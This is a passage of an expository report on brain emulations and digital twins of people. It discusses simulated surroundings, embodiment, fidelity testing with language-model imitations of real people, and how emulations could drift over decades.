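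The simulated world can require this little computation partly because people are easy to fool. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that viewers accept a 20% change in an object's length when they aren't paying direct attention to it, and a 3% change even when they are. They conclude that it matters more for a simulation to be plausible than accurate.

### Surroundings that match what happens

That conclusion is right if the aim is to keep the copy comfortable. But a virtual version of the family house could be convincing down to the smell of the kitchen and still leave out a leak in the real roof. If the copy is to change its mind about selling when the woman does, and for the same reasons, what happens in its surroundings has to match what happens in hers.

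The amount of data isn't the main problem. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that the human senses take in at most about 100 million bits per second. Ten years of input at that rate would fill about 4 petabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe petabyte storage as common in small to mid-sized data centres. A camera crew could in principle record everything the woman saw and heard.

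A recording doesn't respond to the copy, though. If the copy looks left where the woman looked right, the next frame is wrong, and if it asks the roofer a question she didn't ask, the recording has no answer. The clinic couldn't store a reply to every possible movement either. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, cite Daniel Dennett's point that the number of possibilities explodes. The surroundings have to react as the copy acts, so the clinic's remaining options are a live connection to the real world, an invented world, or a simulation of history.

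**A live feed.** Karnofsky suggests connecting a digital person to a robot with cameras and microphones, or giving them a virtual office with email and video calls. Either way, the copy would learn about real events, such as elections, changes in house prices or its brother's divorce, without anyone having to simulate them.

A live feed has to run at real speed. An emulation running at 1/120 of that speed, like the Fudan simulation, would need four months to live through one day of the feed. For an emulation running at a hundred times real speed, a ten-second pause in the brother's conversation would last nearly 17 minutes.

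Even at the right speed, the feed can't show the copy the life the woman would have had. While she is alive, she occupies her place in the world, so the copy has to take a different one. After her death, the feed accurately shows a world without her, in which her brother deals with the leaking roof alone. The copy could help through a robot, but the roofer might not accept its instructions, and the brother might not treat it as he treated his sister.

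**An invented world.** Karnofsky imagines digital people living among simple virtual offices, apartments and parks, in bodies they have designed themselves, with some later moving to places with different physics. Such a world could keep the copy sane and busy. If the brain model is good, the copy would respond to this world as the woman would have, but it would be responding to events that never happened to her.

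The designers of the world would also strongly influence the copy's opinions. If they built a replica of the house in which the roof stayed sound and the father stayed healthy, the copy might keep refusing to sell for decades. It would appear to have preserved the woman's opinion from the Monday very well, but mainly because nothing had given it a reason to reconsider.

**A simulated history.** The computer would start from the state of the world on the Monday and calculate what followed, with the woman still part of her family. The roof would leak, she would pay for the repair or refuse to, and her brother would react. Of the three sources, only this one could show how her life with her family might have continued after the date of her death. It is also by far the most difficult, because the outside world affects the family.

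### Where a simulated history would have to stop

The woman's views about the house depend on her brother, who might need the money if he lost his job. His job depends on his employer, whose decisions depend on customers and lenders. If each person has 150 close contacts, then, ignoring overlaps, there are 22,500 people two steps from the woman, 3.4 million at three steps, and 506 million at four. A fifth step would give 76 billion, about nine times the number of people alive.

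Friends of friends often know one another, so the overlaps are large and the true numbers would be smaller. Most people four steps away have no noticeable effect on her, but the clinic can't tell in advance which ones will. One might sell the company that employs her brother. Counting close contacts also leaves out strangers, such as a driver who doesn't stop at a crossing.

Convincing scenery adds less than a thousandth to the computation needed to emulate the woman's brain, but each additional person modelled in the same detail needs as much computation as she does. The simulation would also need a snapshot of each of them, taken on the same Monday as hers. Otherwise it would have to invent her brother's state of mind, and the simulated history would diverge from the real one by the first family dinner.

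Bostrom's estimate seems to suggest that none of this is a problem. His 2003 paper argues that at least one of three things is true: civilisations almost always die out before they can run huge numbers of simulations of their ancestors, or almost none choose to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. To show that such simulations are affordable, he estimates the cost of all human mental history:

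100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

He gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, though the factors multiply to between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷. The difference hardly matters to his argument. He cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it would finish even 10³⁷ operations in a small fraction of a second.

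The estimate covers the brains and almost nothing else, because Bostrom thinks the computer could skip most of the physical world. It has to calculate only enough to stop the simulated people from noticing irregularities. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. If someone is about to look through an electron microscope, the computer can fill in suitable detail, since the observer usually can't check it against the parts nobody has looked at. His main exception is a computer inside the simulation. The simulation may have to track every logic element in it, because people design computers so that events they can't see produce results they can check.

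In an accurate history, much of the world resembles that exception. Suppose damp gets into a roof beam in the second year and nobody looks at the beam until the seventh. For a convincing world, the computer can wait until then and generate any believable beam, sound or rotten. For an accurate one, the beam must be in the condition the real beam would have been in, which depends on five years of rain, ventilation and fungus that nobody observed. The rot was going to cost the family money before anyone knew about it, and a clot in the father's artery could likewise harm him before anyone found it. The computer therefore can't safely skip something merely because nobody is looking at it, and often the only way to find out whether something will matter is to calculate its effects.

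Bostrom's methods for repairing mistakes wouldn't help either. He suggests that if a simulated person notices an anomaly, the operator could keep the world convincing by editing the person's brain or by going back a few seconds and running the simulation again. But editing the copy's memory would change X(t) in a way that comes neither from the update rule nor from any measurement of the woman. Rerunning events until nobody notices a mistake would change how often different things happen to the copy.

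He also considers simulating only a few people in full and surrounding them with "shadow-people", who have just enough detail to avoid suspicion. He doubts that shadow-people would take much less computation, and isn't sure that something could behave exactly like a human without being conscious. In an accurate history, a shadow brother must also decide to sell when the real brother would have, and to do that reliably he would need much of what makes the real brother who he is.

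A simulated history could still aim for distributional fidelity. If one in five such roofs rots within ten years, the computer could make the beam rot in one run out of five. It would have to keep related events consistent, so that the wet winter that rots the beam also floods the neighbour's cellar. In a hundred runs, the woman might then agree to sell in 60 and refuse in 40. That would be useful to her brother, but nobody could say which of these possible lives she would have had.

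### Whether the surroundings are part of the person

So far, this report has treated the woman's body and house as things that act on her. Some philosophers count them as parts of her mind or her life. If they are right, a clinic that scans only her brain and supplies generic surroundings leaves out part of her, however well the copy works.

Thompson and Cosmelli argue that nobody can explain consciousness by considering the brain alone, and that the smallest system capable of it is probably a whole organism. They start from the brain in a vat, a thought experiment in which a computer sends a disembodied brain the signals it would normally receive from a body. The vat would have to supply blood and adjust the flow to each region as its neurons became more active. Because the brain generates much of its own activity, an outside controller couldn't plan these adjustments in advance, so the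 vat and the brain would have to regulate each other. The vat would also have to return the right sensation for every movement the brain commanded. They argue that a vat that did all this would be a substitute body.

Part of this argument weakens when the brain is software. Simulated neurons don't die if their blood supply fails, so the computer only has to represent the effects of blood on their activity. The point about movement and sensation still applies and supports the roadmap's plan to link a brain model to a body and an environment. But Thompson and Cosmelli ask for sensory and motor systems that are "synthetic, not virtual", and by "body" they mean a system that sustains itself and controls its own contact with the outside world. A robot that could keep itself running might meet this standard, but a virtual body in a virtual office probably wouldn't.

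The usual reply is that they have shown only causal dependence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evolving Enactivism* says that thinking depends causally on the body if the body plays a significant causal role in it, and constitutively if the body is a proper part of the system that thinks. Thompson and Cosmelli describe several philosophers who accept only the causal claim. Ned Block argues that the experience would be the same however the right brain state came about. Jesse Prinz points out that nobody has found cells outside the brain that vary with experience in the right way, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Andy Clark argues that experience may require timing accurate to a millisecond, which the rest of the body is too slow to provide. According to Hanna's *Minding the Body*, Clark holds that neural mechanisms constitute consciousness, while the rest of the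 body and the world only support or trigger it.

Thompson and Cosmelli answer that their critics explain why someone has one experience rather than another, but take for granted that she is conscious. To explain why she is conscious at all, they point to deep brain structures with dense connections to the systems that keep the body alive. They say that a brain without a body wouldn't experience anything, just as a stomach without a body wouldn't digest anything. But they also accept that brain states could determine what someone experiences even if any explanation had to include the body. This is a large concession, because it means their argument gives good reason to supply the copy with something that works like a body, but much less reason to think that this body has to be the woman's own.

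In 1998, Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, which *Making sense of sense making* (2012) summarises as the view that the environment is part of the mind when it is coupled to the brain in the right way. This thesis and Clark's other position seem to conflict but are compatible, because a memory could be partly outside the head even if conscious experience is not. Suppose the woman records every repair to the house in a notebook and consults it as automatically as other people remember things. On the extended view, the notebook may hold some of her memories, and a snapshot without it would be incomplete. Someone who regards the notebook as only a tool should still want the clinic to copy it, because without it her emulation couldn't say when the roof was last repaired.

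In *Staying Alive* (2014), Marya Schechtman defends the person-life view, which holds that to be a person is to live a characteristic kind of life with biological, psychological and social sides. The social side depends partly on how other people treat someone, which a brain scan can't record. For a copy, it would depend partly on whether the original person's brother argued with it about money and expected it at family funerals. A simulated brother could do both, but that would give the copy a place only in a simulated family.

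Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, based on a talk from February 2026, raises a more basic objection, that minds are what bodies do. It accuses supporters of uploading of mistaking a map for the territory, because they pick out a pattern of computation from a continuous tangle of cells, chemistry and tissue and then treat the pattern as the mind. The essay contrasts this tangle with the Ship of Theseus, whose planks a carpenter can replace one by one because they are separate parts with a clear function.

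If that is right, a better simulation of the body wouldn't help, because it would only be a more detailed map. But the essay dismisses the opposing view partly because no experiment could test it, and its own view seems equally hard to test. The essay's argument is also an objection to the claim that the copy would have a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulation could fill a social role without strong metaphysical assumptions, and the argument doesn't show that a sufficiently good model would give the brother the wrong answer.

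For someone building an emulation, the main difference between dependence and parthood is whether a substitute will do. If the woman only depends on her knee, her notebook and her house, anything with the same effects on her brain can replace them, but if they are parts of her, replacing them changes her. Ordinary judgments mostly fit dependence. People who lose a limb or move house remain themselves, and Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point about people with spinal injuries. The surroundings still matter, because someone can lose her house and remain the same person, yet form quite different opinions afterwards.

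### A copy with centuries to think

One proposal deliberately gives a copied person surroundings unlike any in history. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out to specify an AI system's goal precisely without writing down human values directly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, describes the construction as beginning with a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The modelled person arrives at a utility function, U, which gives each possible outcome a score, and the AI's goal is to bring about outcomes with high scores.

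Nobody would necessarily have to run the model. The blog post compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is exactly defined but would be extremely hard to compute. The hope is that a capable AI could approximate U. Christiano presented the construction as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

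The construction requires the woman to respond as she really would, but to circumstances that nobody has ever been in. An accurate simulation of her life would therefore be a mistake. It would give her a job, a leaking roof and a sick father, and she would die after a few decades with most of the thinking undone.

The blog post objects that each choice about those circumstances could change U. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but being able to feel hungry may be part of what makes people care about others who are hungry. The author also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, so the model might need legs and a couch. Someone would also have to choose how long to run the model and whether to disturb the person with occasional crises. The post concludes that these technical decisions are really ethical ones.

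The objection is strong against anyone who hopes for an answer that doesn't depend on the surroundings. It is weaker if several quite different environments would lead the same person to similar values. According to the blog post, her views might settle in the long run, but no one knows whether they would. An environment that was too plain could also damage her judgment long before the first century was over, since sensory deprivation can cause deficits within days.

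Suppose that after 300 years the modelled woman held values she would have rejected on the Monday. The change could have come from careful thought, a badly designed room, or a small error in her learning rule that made her values drift. By the standard of distributional fidelity, these values would be faithful if the real woman might well have reached them after 300 years in the same room, but no one has ever lived that long, so there is no real case for comparison.

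## Testing whether a model of a person is still faithful

While the woman is alive, the clinic can give her and her emulation the same tests and compare the results. The tests have to be able to reveal a fault, and the clinic has to allow for the woman sometimes giving different answers to the same question. Nobody can check what she would have thought after three centuries of reflection.

### Test batteries for emulations

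Linssen and Koene propose two groups of tests for brain emulations. The first compares activity in the original and emulated networks of neurons: how often particular neurons fire, how the gaps between their spikes vary, how closely neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Some of these tests can expose faults in the software even if the scan was perfect. For example, if the simulation advances in time steps that are too long, neurons start to fire in artificial unison. The effect fades as the steps get shorter.

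Matching neural activity is weaker evidence that a model is still faithful than it may seem. In the model networks of Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, firing rates hardly changed when the amount of chaos did. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers can't yet decode spikes in general, so a tester who found a mismatch might not know whether it was harmless or meant that a memory had been lost.

The second group tests thinking and behaviour. In an N-back task, someone watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one N places earlier. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, they must change strategy as the feedback changes. Other tests cover language, motor skill, planning and social understanding. The emulation should get the same results as the original, even where these are poor, so if the woman is dyslexic, her emulation should be too.

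Linssen and Koene would add aptitude tests in the person's own field and questions about particular memories. The memory questions are probably the most useful for identifying her, since a stranger of similar ability could match her on most standard tests. The right answer is whatever she remembers, including her mistakes. If she wrongly believes the kitchen used to be blue, a faithful emulation would believe it too.

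The tests themselves need to be checked for reliability and validity. A reliable test gives consistent results, so the two halves of a questionnaire should roughly agree. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, so two tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings. The clinic could also run versions of the emulation with different time steps or numerical precision and see whether the test detects the difference. Researchers have not agreed on a battery of tests or a pass mark, and Linssen and Koene think a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient.

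They suggest giving the first battery directly after the upload, because leaving a biological body behind could change someone's personality, desires and goals. A tester who waited a year couldn't easily tell whether a difference came from a bad copy or from the experience of living as an emulation. The woman would also have to take the battery before the scan. Her emulation would then remember the questions, so the clinic would need a second set of equal difficulty.

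An early test can't detect slow faults. Suppose an error in the learning rule made old memories lose an extra 1% of their strength each month. The emulation would pass a test on its first evening, but after ten years those memories would have about 30% of the strength they should have. The first result is most useful as a baseline for later ones.

### Scoring a judge's guesses

Another approach is to ask people whether they can tell the copy from the original. Brunet turns their guesses into a score for how indistinguishable the two are:

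I = 1 − |2·accuracy − 1|

Accuracy is the share of correct guesses a judge makes when choosing between two options. A judge who can't tell the difference is right half the time, which gives I = 1, and a judge who is always right gives I = 0. If a judge is right 70% of the time, 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so I = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A judge who is right only 30% of the time also gives I = 0.6, because being wrong that consistently requires noticing a real difference.

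The score depends on the judge and the procedure as well as the copy, so the same copy can have several scores. A stranger can judge only whether the answers sound human and fit any description the tester provided. The woman's husband knows how she argues, what they said to each other last winter, and how she has changed since they met. If a stranger is right 52% of the time and the husband 90%, the copy scores 0.96 with the stranger and 0.2 with the husband. Brunet suggests reporting both the average score and the score with the most discerning judge.

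Brunet wants testers to control the number of messages separately from the time they span. Ten thousand messages in a week might expose contradictions, while ten messages spread over six months might reveal that nothing has happened to the copy in the meantime.

A reliable score also needs many guesses. If the judge guessed only ten times, even a perfect copy would score about 0.75 on average, because luck would usually produce more or fewer than five right answers. A high score can't show that the copy is an emulation, since a good enough imitation would earn it too.

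### Language models that imitate real people

Researchers have measured how well language models imitate particular living people. These models, which many researchers call digital twins, imitate behaviour and are not emulations. But researchers can compare them with the people they imitate, so they provide the best evidence so far on how to test a copy.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated the outcome measures two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, the researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, each person's interview and survey answers and told it to imitate that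 person, withholding the answers it had to predict.

On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were:

| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches | Relative to participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
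| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A relative accuracy of 92% sounds close to perfect, but giving everybody the most common answer already achieves 75% without knowing anything about them. A fairer measure starts from that baseline. The gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points, and the best of these simulations closed 13.5 of them, or about two-thirds. (An earlier version of the study reported a relative accuracy of 85%, which is the figure Brunet quotes.)

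A small part of the interview provided much of the benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The full interviews directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

Brunet treats people's own consistency as a ceiling on how faithful a copy can be. That consistency is a sensible benchmark, but a model can exceed it. The program that always refuses to sell the house matches the woman's answers more often than her own answers match one another, so its relative accuracy would be about 110%, even though it lacks her doubts.

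The simulations did worse in the economic games, where participants decided how much real money to share with a partner or entrust to one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, about the same as predicting the group's average choice for everyone (0.28). When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. Someone's account of their values may not predict what they will do with their money, which would matter to a brother asking about a house sale.

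### How high and low scores can both be right

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) is the largest public dataset for building such twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers, collected in four waves, to 500 questions about their personality, thinking, finances and many other topics. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), the first twins built from it predicted answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

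Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and gave their digital twins the same tasks. The 164 outcomes included whether someone would share a news article and what they thought of employers using algorithms to hire. On average, the twins' answers correlated at only 0.20 with those of the people they modeled.

These twins were still 74.8% accurate. Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1, so predicting 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. Random answers scored 62.9%. The same language model scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with 14 demographic facts. Giving the model more than 500 answers about the person's life therefore raised its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points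 compared with giving it no information.

A model can have high accuracy but low correlation when most people give similar answers. Suppose nearly everyone rates the importance of honesty at 6 or 7 out of 7. A model that always answers 6 will rarely be far off, but its answers don't show who cares about honesty more than other people do. Correlation measures how well the model's answers track those differences, and a constant answer doesn't track them at all.

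The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model given their full profiles might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second ranks the two people correctly.

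Correlations between a model's answers and people's answers can be calculated in different ways. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and compare across people. They note that Park's team, in the version they cite, took one person at a time and compared across questions. The second method gives higher correlations because some statements are more popular than others. A model could correlate well with each person's answers by predicting that most people like holidays more than dentists, without capturing how any two people differ.

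The arithmetic explains only part of the difference. Park's simulations mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while Peng's twins faced new kinds of questions, and most of Peng's results come from an older model, GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations were closer to the person or to a generic simulation built without information about that person. Simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. Peng's twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they modeled. So the better simulations contain real information about individuals, at least on familiar survey topics, but the poor results on the economic games suggest that this information doesn't carry over to everything the person does.

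Predicting a group's results accurately is poor evidence that a model can predict individuals. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly reassigning simulated answers among the people they represent would leave the average and the spread unchanged, even though each person would then have someone else's answers. When they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Toubia's twins, they found that the twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average.

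A more realistic test compares a twin's judgment with what its owner decides after meeting someone. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recorded video calls between strangers who had afterwards rated how much they liked each other. The team set aside 355 calls for testing and built twins of 710 people from their other calls. The twins' ratings of the partners correlated with their owners' at 0.23 to 0.24. The twins correctly identified which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs, which could have been chance.

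Training the twins further on their owners' speech, to make them sound more like their owners, brought no improvement in a preplanned test. In a second, exploratory round, it worsened predictions of how well pairs would get on. The retrained twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls. A copy of the woman could have her voice and turns of phrase without sharing her opinion of the buyer who has just looked around the house.

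### Ten years of messages

Old messages might show how a person develops, which survey answers taken over a few weeks can't. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, obtained some 72,000 private messages from one volunteer, covering about ten years. They tried five ways of making a small language model imitate the volunteer, including training it on the messages and letting it look up relevant ones. The volunteer and the models then answered 60 prompts, half of them everyday conversation and half questions about opinions.

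Seven friends and five strangers ranked the answers by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. The friends, who had known the volunteer for at least three years, put the real answer first more often than any model's answer. The strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked some imitations above the real answers. This is the difference between the husband's score and the stranger's, although with one volunteer and twelve judges it is only a case study.

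Guo and colleagues also varied how far back the messages went. The imitation improved as they added older messages, up to about eight years back, then levelled off and became slightly worse. They suggest that the oldest messages may reflect outdated habits. If so, more data about a person isn't always better, because some of it describes how they used to be. But this part of the study measured only how closely the wording matched, so it doesn't show when the volunteer's opinions went out of date.

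*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) used live conversation instead. In its Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with someone they know and an impostor pretending to be that person, then guesses which is which. In the first study, all the players were people who knew one another well. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than chance.

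In the second study, the lead author had a language model imitate him, using ten years of messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. In 7 of 10 rounds, his friends chose the AI over another friend who was imitating him. When choosing between the AI and the author himself, they correctly chose him in 13 of 20 rounds, an accuracy of 65%, which gives I = 0.7.

None of these results is statistically distinguishable from guessing. Over 20 rounds, even a perfect copy would average about 0.82. If the friends' true accuracy was 65%, the study would have needed about 85 rounds for an 80% chance of showing that they could tell the difference. The AI also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was long out of date when the study appeared.

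The rules may also have made imitation easier. The players had to discuss an invented emergency, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and risked disqualification if they asked unrelated personal questions. So the woman's brother couldn't have asked who sat next to him at their father's funeral. Even so, some friends noticed differences that had little to do with facts. One thought the AI used too many emojis, and another was suspicious because it didn't respond when he called it incompetent. One friend recognised the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party.

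### Stability within a conversation and from day to day

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) measured how far language models stray from a character they are playing. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, the models played an invented student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After every four turns, a panel of four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

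Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Symptoms like these wouldn't largely disappear in a person during one conversation, so this is probably drift in the strict sense. Some of the fall might be normal, because a real student might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation moved on from school. The study had no human students for comparison.

A short reminder to stay in character slowed the decline by 22–27%, and repeating the full description of the student slowed it by 35–38%. The most effective remedy used another model to identify which symptoms had become too weak or too strong, then gave specific instructions for the next reply. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the rating still fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

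A stable character isn't necessarily an accurate one. The most successful method used the model's own rating after the first four turns as the target. If the model had begun with a caricature of a student with ADHD, the corrections would have preserved the caricature. The same could happen if the clinic regularly compared a copy of the woman with how that copy behaved in its first week.

A person also varies from day to day, partly in response to events. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, October 2026) examined this with a test called PsyDyBench. The researchers created 300 fictional employees with traits drawn from published studies, and wrote a story about six working days for each one. Different language models read the same stories and rated how engaged, creative, trusting and safe the employee felt at the end of each day. The researchers analysed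 results from 34 models.

Conscientious people tend to be more engaged at work, and the models got the direction of such relationships between traits and feelings right 84.3% of the time on average. They also mostly got the direction of daily influences on feelings right, but made those influences far too weak. Correlations between an employee's circumstances and feelings on a given day were around 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in studies of real people. Larger models were no better at this.

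A copy with the same weakness would know that bad news upsets the woman, but bad news would barely affect its own mood. Over several years, it might react too little to the events that should change its mind. That is only a guess, because these employees never existed, and six days is too short to show lasting change. Vaid and Whillans say that tracking real changes in particular people is harder and needs data from those people over time.

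### The missing long-term study

In July 2026, Brunet knew of no published study in which judges had interacted with a copy of a person for weeks or months to see when they would detect that it was a copy. None of the studies described here from the following autumn did this either. Leins's and Vaid's characters were fictional, Wellyanto's games lasted ten minutes, and Ye's team used ratings of single conversations to compare twins. Park's participants took the same tests twice, but only two weeks apart. Peng's participants returned after the original survey but answered different questions, so the results can't show how much accuracy the twins lost because the participants had changed.

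Brunet proposes experiments lasting from ten minutes to six months. Each would test several copies of several originals, and the judges would include strangers, colleagues and people close to the original. The researchers would ask separately whether the copy seems to be a machine, whether it is a bad imitation, and whether it is becoming less like the person, and would record how long each judge takes to notice a problem. They would also disable parts of some copies, such as memory or the ability to change with experience, to find out which losses judges notice first.

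It isn't obvious what the woman's husband would notice first. Brunet cites a study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative diseases, which found that changes in a patient's moral character did more than memory loss to make carers feel that the patient had become a different person. He might therefore forgive the copy for forgetting a holiday, but not for being cruel in a way his wife never was. Or he might notice that the copy never holds a grudge and hasn't changed since they met. Brunet plans to test both possibilities.

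Judges might overlook a change of opinion in someone who still sounded familiar, so the original would also have to take the same tests repeatedly. Suppose the researchers question the woman on the first day, then twice more a year later, two weeks apart. Her two later sets of answers agree 80% of the time, but only 70% of her first-day answers still match. A copy that perfectly preserved her first-day answers would then match about 70% of her current ones. If a copy that had been running all year matched 75%, it would have anticipated some of her changes, but if it matched 60%, it would be less accurate than the unchanged copy.

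Researchers should also compare changes directly, by checking whether the copies of people who became more attached to their homes also became more attached. A copy that never changes gets no credit on this measure, however well it predicts people's stable traits.

Measuring change takes more data than measuring a trait. If people's scores correlate at 0.8 over two weeks and 0.7 over a year, only about a third of the variation in their one-year changes is real, and the rest is noise. Questioning everyone twice at the start and twice at the end, and averaging each set of results, would raise the real share to half. Questioning them four times at each point would raise it to two-thirds. A study that measured each original once a year might mistake noise in the original's scores for real change and wrongly conclude that the copy had failed to keep up.

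A copy could also disagree with the woman because their experiences over the year differed. To allow for this, the researchers could describe the same new situation to both, such as an offer from a neighbour to buy half the garden. The copy would give the probability of each answer, and the researchers would score these probabilities against her answer. They would need some copies that received her news and others that didn't, and some that received regular corrections. For comparison, her brother could predict her answers too. If he predicted them better than every copy, the family would have little reason to consult a copy while they could ask him.

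Researchers could start such a study now with language-model twins, but they could do so with a brain emulation only if the scan left the original alive.

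## Staying faithful for decades or centuries after the original is gone

Once the woman has died, nobody can give her and her emulation the same test. Her family may still want the emulation to be faithful to her, but over eighty or three hundred years they could mean three different things by that. They might want it to develop as she would have, to keep the values she had, or to stay able to function in a world she never saw.

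Suppose she had died a week after the Monday scan and left the house to a family trust, with her emulation as the trustee. Eighty years later, the house needs rewiring, the trust can't pay for it, and her brother's grandchildren quarrel about the bill. If the emulation had developed as she would have, it might well agree to sell, because in the version where she lived, she changed her mind within ten years. If it had kept her Monday values, it would refuse. If it had only stayed able to function, it would understand the current tax rules and the electrician's report, but that wouldn't determine its decision.

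Each aim conflicts with the others. To manage the house well, the trustee has to read eighty years of family letters, and reading them is the kind of experience that changes people's minds. If the family hid the letters to protect the trustee's values, the trustee would make bad decisions. Developing as she would have also conflicts with staying capable. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, puts the chance of dementia at about one in three for people who reach 90. An exact model of her ageing brain would run the same risk, and dementia would leave the trustee unable to manage the house.

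It isn't even clear what keeping her values would involve. On the Monday, she wanted to keep the house because it brought the family together. Eighty years later, it drives them apart. A trustee that still wanted to bring the family together would now sell the house, while one that still wanted to keep the house would refuse, and either could fairly claim to be loyal to her. She may never have thought about which mattered more, because on the Monday she didn't have to choose.

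### What makes a running emulation drift

Drift, in the sense of change outside the range of ways she could have developed, is a failure of the first aim. A slightly wrong learning rule can cause it, but not every error in the rule gets worse with time. Suppose that recalling a memory strengthens it at a rate r, and that it fades in proportion to its strength, S, at a rate k:

dS/dt = r − kS

The memory's strength settles at r/k. If the emulation's k is 1% too high, the memory settles about 1% weaker than it should be and stays that way for three centuries.

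Other processes feed on themselves. The more someone resents her brother, the more she broods, and brooding adds to the resentment. If it adds to S at a rate a for each unit of S, then:

dS/dt = (a − k)S

If a and k are equal in her brain, the resentment stays constant. If the emulation's a is too high by 0.01 per year, the resentment grows as exp(0.01t). It is about 1.1 times as strong as it should be after ten years, 2.7 times after a century and 20 times after three centuries. Her brain would presumably have some limit that stopped this growth. But a modeller who fitted the rule to a few years of data might miss the limit, because nobody in the data had come near it.

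Rounding can also change what an emulation learns. In a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.00098. If a small experience should raise the strength of a synapse from 1 to 1.0004, the computer rounds the result back to 1. A thousand such experiences should raise it to 1.4, but they leave it at 1. An emulation with this fault would learn from shocks but not from small, everyday experiences. Engineers can avoid this by using more bits, or by making the computer round up or down at random, so that it rounds 1.0004 up about 41% of the time and is right on average.

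If a failing chip changes one bit in the strength of a single synapse, the effect will probably disappear in the brain's ordinary noise, but a changed bit in the forgetting rate, which the software applies to every synapse, makes the whole mind forget too fast or too slowly. The operators would also have to replace the hardware. If they did so every ten years, they would move the emulation thirty times in three centuries, and each move could change the update rule slightly, for instance by adding numbers in a different order. A short comparison of the old and new versions would miss a fault that took decades to show.

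Even with flawless software, an emulation could live a life that no human has had. *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. Ems needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. They can also run at almost any speed, at a cost roughly proportional to it, and Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks. If the brother wrote to his sister's emulation every Sunday, it would wait 19 subjective years for each letter. An emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would experience only about five weeks in a century. It would hardly have time to change, but its family would die during those weeks.

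Copying creates a further problem because people choose which copies to keep. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of the woman. Each year it keeps the ten that complain least and makes ten copies of each. No individual copy is faulty, but after ten years the survivors have passed through ten rounds that each kept one copy in ten. If complaining less in a given year were pure luck, a copy that nobody selected would have about a one in ten billion chance of the same run of luck. The brother would therefore learn very little from the survivors about how his sister was likely to have developed.

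Without selection, many copies would be useful. Hanson notes that ems could watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs to see how their own lives are likely to turn out. A hundred copies in different surroundings would give the family a sample of the ways she could have developed. But the copies would all share one learning rule. If it were wrong, they would all drift in the same direction, and the family might take their agreement as evidence that she would have developed that way too.

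### Whether minds grow rigid with experience

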